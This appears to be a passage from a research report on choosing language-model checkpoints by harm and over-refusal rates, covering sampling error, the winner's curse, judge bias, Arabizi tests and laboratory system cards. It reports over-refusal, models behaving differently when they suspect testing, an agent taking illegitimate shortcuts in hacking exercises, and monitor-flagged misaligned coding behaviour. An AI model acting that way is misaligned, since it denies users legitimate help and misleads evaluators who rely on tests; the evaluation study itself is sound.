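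Choosing by accuracy alone can be just as wasteful. On science questions, the most accurate Llama 8B checkpoint was 2.2 points more accurate than the least harmful one but gave twice as many harmful responses (6.7% against 3.3%). The argument of Vishnubhotla and colleagues is therefore a better reason to set a minimum for capability than to choose the most accurate checkpoint. A team that sets both a minimum for capability and a maximum for harm can apply them in either order, since the same checkpoints will pass.

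A capability requirement also exposes broken models. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. Requiring a minimum response quality would remove such checkpoints. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), for example, applies a 4.5% limit on anomalous responses when selecting checkpoints by how much they flatter users.

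### Who sets the limits, and when

Zbib and colleagues recommend that the deployer set the target. A moderation service may then choose a high H, while an assistant that handles sensitive but harmless questions needs a low B. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian likewise expect deployment teams to set an agent's operating point according to their tolerance for risk. The people who trained the model can say what is achievable, but they shouldn't set the limits alone, because they may already have a favourite checkpoint.

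Fixing the limits before seeing any results matters because a team that has seen them can pick any checkpoint on the Pareto front and then write a limit that selects it. Setting the cap on B at that checkpoint's own value is enough. In the invented list, a cap of 10% selects checkpoint 2, 12% selects checkpoint 3, 30% selects checkpoint 5, and no cap selects checkpoint 6.

There is a statistical reason too. *CASEL* (2026) sets a threshold on the estimated risk of an agent's actions, below which the agent acts without further checks. If n test actions fall below a threshold fixed in advance and their average harm is r, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is no more than

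r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

A team that tries K thresholds has to replace 1/δ with K/δ. With 1,000 test actions and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for one threshold and 5.8 for the best of forty.

*PragReST* (2026) describes a fixed procedure in which every checkpoint of a model answers the same questions, the same judge scores the answers, and the checkpoint with the highest score wins. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) similarly fixed the threshold for a detector of unsafe conversations before the final test. They chose the threshold that caught the most unsafe conversations while wrongly flagging at most 5% of harmless ones. On new conversations of the same type, the detector wrongly flagged 8.6% of harmless ones. If the researchers had adjusted the threshold after seeing the test results, readers would not know that the detector had exceeded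 the 5% limit.

### When nothing passes

None of the six invented checkpoints has both an H of at least 95% and a B of at most 10%, so the team needs a better model. With a limit on H alone, the team would not learn this, because checkpoint 6 always refuses and so meets any target for H.

If a model already in use meets the limits, the team can keep it. Luo and colleagues replaced their current stop-sign model only if a new one improved the main measure by at least one percentage point. In the pedestrian task, any improvement was enough. They also tested accepting every new model in that task, and found that the fourth round would have lowered ReCogDrive's collision-free rate from 75.1% to 70.1%.

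The team can also search more widely. No mixed-trained version of Fanar reached an H of 95%, but a version with DPO training had an H of 97.2% and a B of 30.1%. Whether that B is acceptable depends on the limit, which Zbib and colleagues did not set.

A team can also add a guard, a separate model that screens requests or answers, but the team has to measure the model and guard together. For the selected version of Fanar, adding a guard raised B from 14.0% to 22.0% and H from 90.0% to 93.7%. For the other four models, the guard lowered H from above 92% to between 82.4% and 89.9%, so all four missed the 90% target. The guard does not officially support Arabic, which may be part of the reason.

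Finally, the team can relax the limit. This is reasonable if whoever set it has learned something about the consequences of errors, for instance that harmful requests are rarer than expected. A checkpoint nearly passing is not a reason to relax it, since some checkpoint will nearly pass almost any limit.

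## Sampling error, repeated selection and conditions outside the test

A checkpoint that meets every limit on the test can still fail to meet them in use. This is partly because a test has only a few hundred or a few thousand cases, so chance affects any score.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a checkpoint does nothing unsafe in n test cases. If its true unsafe-action rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

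p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases with no unsafe actions, the upper limit on the unsafe-action rate is 1%, and after 30 it is nearly 10%. A checkpoint that scores zero on 300 cases could therefore still take up to 10,000 unsafe actions over a million similar requests. The same rule applies to over-refusal. A checkpoint that answers all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts could still refuse up to 1.2% of such prompts.

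If the checkpoint was chosen as the best of several, the upper limit on its failure rate is higher. For the best of 20, a cautious correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/20, which gives a limit of about 6/n, or 2% for 300 cases with no failures.

The cases also have to be independent, but many tests contain several wordings of each request. With m wordings per request and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, n cases carry about as much information as n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. For example, 300 prompts might consist of 50 requests worded six ways each. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 86 independent cases, and the upper limit if no failures are observed is 3.4% instead of 1%.

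### The lowest of twenty rates

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true unsafe-action rate of 2%, and the team tests each on 500 cases. The number of unsafe actions in each test follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. The lowest of 20 independent counts averages 4.7, or 0.9% of cases. If the team picks the checkpoint with the lowest count, it will on average report less than half the true rate for a checkpoint that is no safer than the other 19.

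An ordinary confidence limit gives little protection against the error introduced by picking the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true unsafe-action rate of 2% and are each tested on 500 cases. If a checkpoint takes four or fewer unsafe actions, its 95% upper limit falls below 2% and so excludes the true rate. This happens about 3% of the time for a single checkpoint, but about 43% of the time for the one with the fewest unsafe actions out of the 20.

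Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of public rankings of language models, points out that it affects private tests too. Keeping the prompts secret stops developers from training on them, but a model can still score well by chance.

Real checkpoints do differ, so a low score is partly deserved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the best candidate's measured advantage overstates its real one. On fresh test cases, the expected overstatement is

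κ × σₑ² / √(σ_q² + σₑ²)

where κ is the 1.87 used above for 20 candidates, σ_q is the standard deviation of the candidates' true rates, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the random error. The table applies it to 20 checkpoints whose true rates average 2% with a standard deviation of half a point.

| Test cases per checkpoint | Winner's measured rate | Winner's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
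| 2,000 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

These are averages, and the first row is rough because the measured rate is so close to zero. As the test grows, the selected checkpoint's measured rate gets worse while its true rate gets better. A team whose best score gets worse when it moves to a larger test may therefore have chosen a better checkpoint.

*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) observes that models trained from the same base often succeed or fail on the same prompts, so checkpoints share some of their sampling error. An error that all the checkpoints share can't affect which one is selected, so it adds nothing to the selection bias. If half the variance of the error were shared, the gap between the lowest measured rate and the true 2% would shrink by about 30%, and the selected checkpoint would score about 1.2%. But if the prompts happen to be easy, the shared error makes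 every checkpoint look safer than it is, and comparing them won't reveal this.

### Fresh cases for the winner

The remedy for the selection bias is to test the chosen checkpoint again on cases that played no part in the choice. Its luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so the second score is right on average. Chang and colleagues split their test questions in half, and the chosen checkpoint's lead almost vanished on the half not used to choose it. There was some of this bias even when they chose the checkpoint that agreed most often with the others, a rule that doesn't use the correct answers. That checkpoint was 0.28 points ahead of the last checkpoint on the half used to choose it, and 0.03 points behind on the other half.

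The held-out set needs both harmful and harmless requests, and enough of them for a good checkpoint to pass. For example, the team might want 95% confidence that the selected checkpoint's unsafe-action rate is below 1% when its true rate is 0.5%.

| Fresh cases | Most unsafe actions allowed | Chance that the checkpoint passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |

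With 300 cases, a checkpoint with half the permitted failure rate would fail the test more than three times out of four. The team would then be tempted to test the runner-up on the same cases, and the set would no longer be held out. A checkpoint with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through all 300 cases without a failure. If ten such checkpoints take the test and their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

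### Errors that more prompts don't remove

A larger test does not correct for a judge that mislabels responses. Zbib and colleagues had two people label 300 responses in a blinded audit. The two agreed on whether a response was a refusal 89.0% of the time, and the automatic judge matched their final labels about as often, at 88.7% (95% interval 85.3–91.7%). With 10,823 harmless prompts, the sampling error in B is less than a percentage point either way, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

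On the balanced part of the audit, the judge put B 6.6 points too low and H 5.3 points too high, so both errors flattered the models. Random mislabelling would do the opposite. If the judge recognises a share s of real refusals and wrongly labels a share f of other responses as refusals, then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If s and f are the same for all prompts, the measured gap between H and B is (s − f) times the true gap, so it can't be larger than the true gap. Here the gap was 65.3 points with the judge's labels and 53.4 with the human labels. The judge's error rates must therefore have differed between harmful and harmless prompts, perhaps because the prompt affected how it classified the answer. A team that wants to correct B and H has to audit the two kinds of prompt separately.

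If H were also 5.3 points too high at the selected checkpoints, the best of them would fall from 92.8% to 87.5%, and all five models would miss the 90% target. The overestimate is probably smaller there, because a model that refuses more leaves the judge fewer other responses to mistake for refusals. It still makes sense to use a different judge for the final check, so that the same judging error doesn't inflate both the selection score and the final score. Zbib and colleagues tried a second judge, Aya Expanse 32B, which matched the human labels 91.0% of the time. The difference between the judges was too small to show which is better.

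Training is partly random, and the result depends on a starting number called the seed. Zbib and colleagues repeated each selected recipe with two more seeds. The standard deviation across the three runs was at most 0.6 points for B and 1.1 for H. Four models had an H above 90% in all three runs, but Fanar did in only two, and its average was 89.95%.

Fanar's selected run could have been a case of the winner's curse, since it was the only one of 12 in a comparison of data mixtures and file orders to reach 90%. The repeats scored close to it, so luck in training explains little of its score. Luck with the prompts could still have affected the result, because the three runs were tested on the same AraSafe prompts that the researchers had used to choose the recipe. With 1,254 harmful prompts, the margin of error on H is about 1.7 points either way. Fanar is about as likely to miss the target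 as to meet it.

The variation can be much larger when the training data has nothing to do with safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, from which earlier researchers had removed safety-related questions. They ran each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, and gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests. After four epochs on one dataset, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

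That is the largest gap they describe, so the usual one is smaller. They also tested single checkpoints five times each, letting the model choose its words partly at random, as most products do. The results varied between tests, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One checkpoint refused a request to insult Asian students and reprimanded the user on one attempt, but wrote the insults on another. A single test run can therefore make a checkpoint look safer than it is, even with a perfect judge.

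The fine-tuned Llama models were also more harmful on average at a temperature (the amount of randomness in word choice) of 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral showed no clear difference. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at every setting that users can choose. A team short of computing time would probably benefit more from repeating the test on two or three leading checkpoints than from testing another ten once.

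Retraining with new seeds shows whether a recipe reliably produces good checkpoints, which matters if the team plans to reuse the recipe. But a team about to release a particular checkpoint needs to test that checkpoint repeatedly on new prompts.

### The same requests in another script

A fresh sample of prompts resembles the old one, but users may write in ways that appear in neither. For example, many Arabic speakers type Arabic in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi. Zbib and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini convert 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts from standard Arabic to Arabizi. They tested the original models on both versions and the selected checkpoints on the Arabizi version. The table gives B / H in per cent.

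| Model | Original model, standard Arabic | Original model, Arabizi | Selected checkpoint, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 10.8 / 94.8 | 45.0 / 70.0 | 43.3 / 74.8 |
| Fanar | 5.8 / 93.3 | 3.3 / 43.8 | 2.5 / 53.3 |
| Llama | 16.0 / 94.3 | 49.6 / 83.8 | 57.1 / 88.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 6.0 / 86.2 | 14.6 / 22.9 | 19.6 / 34.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 4.0 / 88.6 | 8.3 / 30.0 | 11.2 / 43.3 |

The selected checkpoints all had an H of about 90% or higher on AraSafe, which is mostly standard Arabic. None reached 90% on Arabizi, and three stayed below 55%. The extra training still raised H on Arabizi for every model, so some of what they learned carried over.

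The models failed in different ways. Fanar refused few prompts of either kind, but its d′ on Arabizi was still about 2.0, not far below its value on AraSafe, so its main problem was a misplaced threshold. Llama came closest to the target for H, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts, and its d′ fell from 2.2 to 1.0. Qwen 3B's d′ was only 0.5, which means it barely separated harmful requests from harmless ones. No threshold would have given it an acceptable B and H on Arabizi.

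The exact figures are uncertain. In a check of 30 converted prompts, people found six unnatural and two invalid or changed in meaning. The judge's accuracy on Arabizi was 77.5%, and the human labellers agreed with each other 75% of the time. Still, errors of that size can't turn a true H of 90% into 35%. It is less clear how dangerous the missing refusals were, because a model that doesn't understand a request may reply with harmless nonsense. The audit contained only ten such Arabizi responses, too few to tell.

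Milder changes of language also mattered. ALLaM's B rose from 10.8% in standard Arabic to 31.3% in Egyptian dialect, while its H hardly changed. A team that tested only harmful prompts in Egyptian would have missed the rise in B. Zbib and colleagues recommend a separate evaluation for every script and dialect users will write in.

Being tested can also change how a model behaves, because recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found such statements in 13–52% of written reasoning, depending on the model and test, and models tend to refuse more when they make them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed, but a checkpoint's caution under test may not match its caution in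 use.

### Choosing with a test and training against it

All this might suggest that choosing by a test spoils it in the same way as training on it. There is a good argument that choosing does less damage. Suppose 10% of a team's candidates are good, and a test gives the right verdict 90% of the time on good and bad candidates alike. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 good ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 bad ones. Half of the candidates that pass are good, compared with a tenth of those that took the test. In terms of odds,

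odds after passing = odds before × P(pass if good) / P(pass if bad)

which here is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1.

Suppose the team adds the test to training and penalizes failure. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty. If a bad model needs only a slight change to pass, training may well make that change without fixing the underlying problem. If so, nearly every bad model passes, and a candidate that passes is still about 10% likely to be good. Choosing among finished candidates can't have this effect, because it doesn't change them.

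The argument depends on bad candidates usually failing the test. If the test measures only safety and all 900 bad candidates are bad because they over-refuse, all 900 pass, even if none were trained against the test. Only 90 of the 990 candidates that pass are good, or 9%, which is slightly worse than picking at random.

The next table uses a more realistic pool, in which 300 candidates over-refuse and 600 are unsafe. The safety test correctly classifies 90% of good and unsafe candidates, but every over-refusing candidate passes it. A second test, for over-refusal, is correct 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first test's.

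| | All candidates | Pass the safety test | Pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Over-refusing | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| Unsafe | 600 | 60 | 54 |
| Share that is good | 10% | 20% | 49% |

The safety test alone doubles the share of good candidates, but it also raises the share that over-refuse from 30% to 67%. Adding the second test lowers the over-refusing share to roughly half.

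### Tests that training has already used

One reply to this argument is that training and testing already overlap. Ordinary training uses proxies for good behaviour, such as preference labels, reward models and example refusals. A safety test that resembles these proxies partly measures what the model has practised, so bad candidates may pass it more often than the team expects. Keeping the test prompts out of training doesn't solve this if the training prompts are very similar and the same judge scores both.

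The reply also points out that training on a stand-in can be worth the loss of a useful test. Suppose that adding the test to training raises the share of good candidates from 10% to 60%, but every candidate now passes. The test can no longer separate good candidates from bad ones, but a candidate that passes is 60% likely to be good, compared with 50% when the team used the test only for choosing. If training raised the share to just 30%, the team would have done better to use the test only for choosing. The formula for the odds covers both cases because it includes the odds before the test and the two chances of passing, all of which training can change.

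Over-refusal is a fairly clear case for using some of the evidence in training. The Arabic models trained without harmless examples refused almost everything, so no sensible team would leave such examples out to keep its measure of B independent of training. It can instead train on some kinds of harmless request and test on others. A model that has learned only to answer questions about killing computer processes would then still fail on held-out questions about overdoses.

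### When the choosing goes on for months

Selecting checkpoints by a safety metric undermines the metric less than training on it does, but only if there is little selection. The earlier calculation, in which half the passing candidates were good, assumed that each candidate had an independent 10% chance of being good. Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent in this way. Suppose instead that 10% of runs are good and that a run's 20 checkpoints are either all good or all bad. If the test's errors are independent, a bad run has an 88% chance of producing at least one checkpoint that passes. Finding a passing checkpoint therefore raises the chance that the run is good only from 10% to 11%.

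The number of checkpoints that pass is much more informative. Typically, 18 of 20 checkpoints would pass in a good run and two in a bad one. A team that records only the winning checkpoint loses this evidence. If two checkpoints pass but the checkpoints a few steps before and after them fail, the most likely explanation is that both passes are test errors.

After a run fails, teams also change the mixture of refusals or the learning rate, keep what scored better and try again. This is a slow, manual form of training on the test, and it can find the test's weak spots just as an automatic method can.

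Hu and Tang tested an automated version of this process, in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for answering questions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the fixed set, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In the runs where they scored every rewrite on the separate questions, most rewrites after the first round made the results worse.

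These loops optimised accuracy, and a team comparing checkpoints usually makes fewer decisions on more cases, so the inflation would probably be smaller. The remedy is still to score on cases that played no part in the selection. In these loops, scoring the first and last versions on 64 such questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate could still be off by about six points.

The winner's curse can help protect a team from replacing its current model with one that is no better. If the team chose the current model for its high score, that score is probably inflated, and a new candidate has to beat it on the same test. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* proves that, under certain conditions, the risk of such a replacement stays within the level the team has set. One condition is that the team fixes the new candidate without using the earlier test results, which rules out most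 of the adjustments teams make between runs. A current model with a lucky score can also prevent a better candidate from being chosen. The protection applies only to the comparison between the two models, so the team still needs fresh cases to measure how often the model it keeps acts unsafely or refuses a harmless request.

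## What laboratories report about harm and refusal before a release

Companies usually release a language model with a system card or technical report that describes how they tested the model and what they found. Outsiders rarely see the checkpoints a company rejected, so these documents are the main public evidence of how it balances harm against over-refusal.

Meta published separate rates for harm and refusal with Llama 3 in 2024. The violation rate was the share of harmful prompts that drew a response breaking the company's rules, and the false refusal rate was the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. OpenAI's early system cards reported a "not unsafe" score and a "not over-refuse" score. A model that refuses everything would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second. OpenAI has since replaced the second score with measures of helpfulness, which can hide refusals.

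### GPT-5 against o3

Besides their controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared two released models: o3, a reasoning model OpenAI trained to refuse, and GPT-5, which it trained on safe completions. They used the same ChatGPT prompts and the same four-point helpfulness scale. GPT-5 was substantially more helpful and also safer, especially on dual-use requests, and its remaining failures were less severe.

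One prompt asked for the electrical details of a circuit that sets off fireworks from a distance. o3 answered in full, but refused in one sentence when the researchers reworded the request to sound more sinister. GPT-5 declined to give the details even for the neutral wording, but pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A professional pyrotechnician might well call that over-refusal. A "not over-refuse" score would have to count the answer as either a refusal or a success, while the helpfulness scale allows partial credit.

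But an average on that scale doesn't reveal B. If a model refuses 5% of harmless requests (1 point each) and answers the rest perfectly (4 points each), it averages 3.85. A model that never refuses but sometimes gives slightly incomplete answers can also average 3.85.

Yuan and colleagues reported results for harmless, dual-use and malicious requests separately, which helps readers look for over-refusal in the harmless group. But the model that sorted the requests tended to choose the more harmful category, and it labelled some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. Harmless requests that sound dangerous may therefore have been left out of the harmless group.

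### GPT-6

The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of test conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A model that refused everything would score very well. OpenAI covers over-refusal in a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, scores higher than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both.

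An improvement on both measures is better evidence than a higher safety score, because it is still an improvement no matter how a reader weighs the two kinds of error. But the text gives no rates alongside the chart, so a reader can't tell what the improvement would mean for a particular product.

The choice of test cases also favours the newer model. OpenAI built its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A new model that failed just as often overall, but on different conversations, would still score better on this test.

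The same applies to the jailbreak tests, whose prompts came from models told to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, and Astra resisted 97.3% (95% interval 95.6% to 98.7%). The widths of the published intervals suggest that each category had roughly 350 to 400 prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and the headline figure averages the two halves. Astra's 91.5% on cybersecurity attacks could, for example, mean that it resisted 100% of the attacks in the half used in training and 83% of those from the attacker kept out of it.

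OpenAI later added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Luna, the cheapest, resisted 87.5% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 79.8% for Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores "may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones", which the jailbreak scores alone would not reveal.

Some of the card's tests for agents are harder to interpret. In one, the models attempted difficult hacking exercises that offered an illegitimate shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 59.6% of cases and solved the exercise properly in 0.3%. Astra never tried the shortcut and solved 1.3%. An agent that gave up immediately would also never try the shortcut, and would solve only 1.3 percentage points fewer exercises than Astra, so we can't tell from these two rates how hard Astra tried.

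OpenAI also simulated the use of GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged 42 serious cases of misaligned behaviour, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. Here too, an agent that did nothing would get no flags, so the comparison should include each model's task completion rate.

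### Claude

For single requests, Anthropic separately reports a harmless response rate on prompts that break its rules and a refusal rate on benign prompts about sensitive topics. The table shows figures from several releases.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27 | 0.71 |
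| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84 | 0.06 |

The harmless response rate for Opus 4.1 is from Anthropic's August 2025 card. The refusal rate for Opus 4.1 and both figures for Opus 4.5 are from *Claude Opus 4.5*, by the commentator Mowshowitz. The other two rows are from *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic changed its test categories during this period, so both measures are safely comparable only between the last two rows.

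Mowshowitz called the test of harmful requests saturated at 99.78% and argued that the refusal rate on harmless ones was now "the real test". Anthropic then introduced harder sets of both kinds in its card for Opus 4.6. This makes sense because a company that makes only the harmful set harder can see small improvements in safety but not how many more harmless requests the model refuses as a result.

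A team choosing between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview based only on how often they respond harmfully would take Opus 4.6. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the published rates hold in use, then over a million requests Mythos Preview would give about 14 more harmful responses than Opus 4.6 but refuse about 6,500 fewer harmless requests. Mythos Preview is the better choice unless one harmful response is worse than roughly 450 refusals. In practice, the rates of harmful responses and refusals would probably both be lower, perhaps by different factors, because the test prompts concentrate on sensitive subjects.

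According to *Section 8*, almost the whole gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of those questions, and Opus 4.6 failed less than 5%. If they account for the whole gap, they can make up at most about 7% of the overall score. Without that category, the two models would look about equally safe, and Mythos Preview would be the obvious choice.

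The later cards describe similar trade-offs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model rarely refused benign requests and that its harmless response rate was slightly below Opus 5's, again mainly because of drug questions. Of the models compared as agents on security tasks, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use work most often and refused malicious requests least often.

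Claude Sonnet 5 had changed in the opposite direction. On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Both results look like a change in how readily the model refuses, with no clear sign that it had become better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Anthropic reports both measures; a summary that gave only refusals of malicious requests would have hidden the tradeoff, making Sonnet 5 look like an improvement and Opus 5.5 a decline.

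### Beam

Reflection reports both rates in the abstract of its technical report. On average across conversation turns and categories of harm, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, which puts B at about 18.5%. Reflection adds that Beam has the highest refusal rate on harmful requests of any open-weight model on the Pareto front.

This claim means only that Beam refused more harmful requests than the other open-weight models in the comparison. The model with the highest H is normally on the front whatever its B, so being on the front doesn't show that Beam balances the two.

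Unusually, Reflection's report includes data on versions the company did not release. It gives the relative changes in both rates when reinforcement learning produced the safety teacher, and again when Beam learned from that teacher and a more general one. If those changes were measured on the same test as the release figures, readers can work backwards to approximate rates for all three versions.

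| Version | B (%) | H (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safety teacher's reinforcement learning | 17 | 86 |
| Safety teacher | 26 | 93 |
| Released Beam | 18.5 | 88.9 |

Choosing by H alone would favour the safety teacher, which refuses about a quarter of harmless requests, although Reflection used it for training and not as a candidate for release. The separation d′ is about 2.0 for the first version and 2.1 for the other two, so learning from both teachers mostly moved the threshold back towards its starting point.

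Reflection's comparison of model sizes is also about an early version of the safety teacher on a preliminary test, so it doesn't show how a smaller Beam would have done at release.

### The documents side by side

| Release | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Details of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Share of answers that are safe | Helpfulness of safe answers, 1 to 4 | About 9,000 prompts, four answers each |
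| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 97.84% harmless responses | 0.06% refused | Harmful requests in seven languages |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Somewhat more undesirable responses than recent Claude models | "Rarely over-refused" | Final snapshot unless the card notes otherwise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5 | "Rarely over-refused" | Separate tests of agents |
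| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Safe completion rate | Chart of helpfulness | No production safeguards; 95% intervals for fixed jailbreak tests |
| Beam (2026) | 88.9% refused or redirected | 81.5% answered | Average over conversation turns and categories |

Google has sometimes given less. According to Mowshowitz, its document for Gemini 3 Pro named safety tests without giving the results.

Beam's B is about 300 times that of Mythos Preview, but the two companies used different prompts and different rules for what counts as a refusal, so it would be a mistake to rank companies by this table. A single model's rate can also change greatly with the prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.71% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test and 33% of the ordinary protein-design tasks that Weidener and colleagues gave it. Most customers would learn more from Anthropic's figure, except biology companies,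 for which the protein-design figure would be more informative.

### Which model the figures describe

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company takes snapshots (checkpoints) at various points in training, and the results come from the final ones unless the card notes otherwise. This keeps readers from mistaking an early checkpoint's results for those of the released model. But "final" could mean the last checkpoint of the run or the one the company chose after comparing several.

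A model name can also cover more than one version. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, the July versions stayed in use under the same names in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI notes in the GPT-6 card that results for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. If a reader compares a new model's score with its predecessor's score from the original card, the older score may therefore come from a different version and a different test than the new card uses.

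The model tested for the card may also differ from the product. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share the same parameters, but Fable has extra safeguards. For version 5.1, Anthropic ran its standard harmlessness tests on Mythos, so the low over-refusal rate was measured without Fable's extra safeguards.

Those filters can matter more than the model's own refusals. When the first version of Fable came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. If they triggered in 4% of sessions and a tenth of those were harmless, they interrupted 0.4% of all sessions unnecessarily. A less capable Claude model then answered instead, so this was a milder failure than a refusal.

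The developer's instructions also change the results. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its chat site made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. Such instructions can make a model refuse more harmless requests, so customers need B measured with or without them, depending on which setup they plan to use.

### What an outsider can and cannot infer

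A low refusal rate on a reasonable set of harmless prompts shows that a company has not released a model that refuses everything, but not how the company chose the checkpoint. In the earlier invented list of six checkpoints, a reader who saw only the released model's B of 11% and H of 94% could not tell whether the team had required an H of at least 90%, maximised the area on the trade-off plot, or picked the bend in the curve by eye. All three rules lead to checkpoint 3, and a random choice could have too.

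Outsiders usually find it hard to tell how many checkpoints a company compared and whether it tested the one it chose on new prompts. Without knowing both, they can't judge how much of a good score is luck.

Readers can sometimes work out a test's minimum size from the reported rate. If a refusal rate of 0.06% is a simple share, the test must have included at least about 1,500 answers, because in a smaller test a single refusal would round to 0.07% or more. One refusal in 1,600 answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.35%, while 12 in 20,000 would lower that limit to 0.10%. Either way, Mythos Preview's B is probably lower than the 0.71% measured for Opus 4.6, but the smaller test would leave much more doubt about the size of the difference.

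The documents that explain checkpoint choice, such as those for Paritok-4B and InstructGPT, mostly describe smaller or older models. A current system card could explain it in a short table giving B and H for the last few candidates, the rule for choosing among them, and the chosen checkpoint's results on fresh prompts. Readers could then check whether the company had passed over a checkpoint that was nearly as safe and refused far fewer harmless requests.

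## How laboratories decide to release, hold back or withdraw a model

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff advises on whether a model is safe enough to release and recommends which safeguards it needs. The company's leadership decides whether to approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

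OpenAI's framework covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, the framework forbids its release until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

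GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, for its ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI then judged the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts raised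 while employees used the model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the standard.

OpenAI would like these reviews to rest on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

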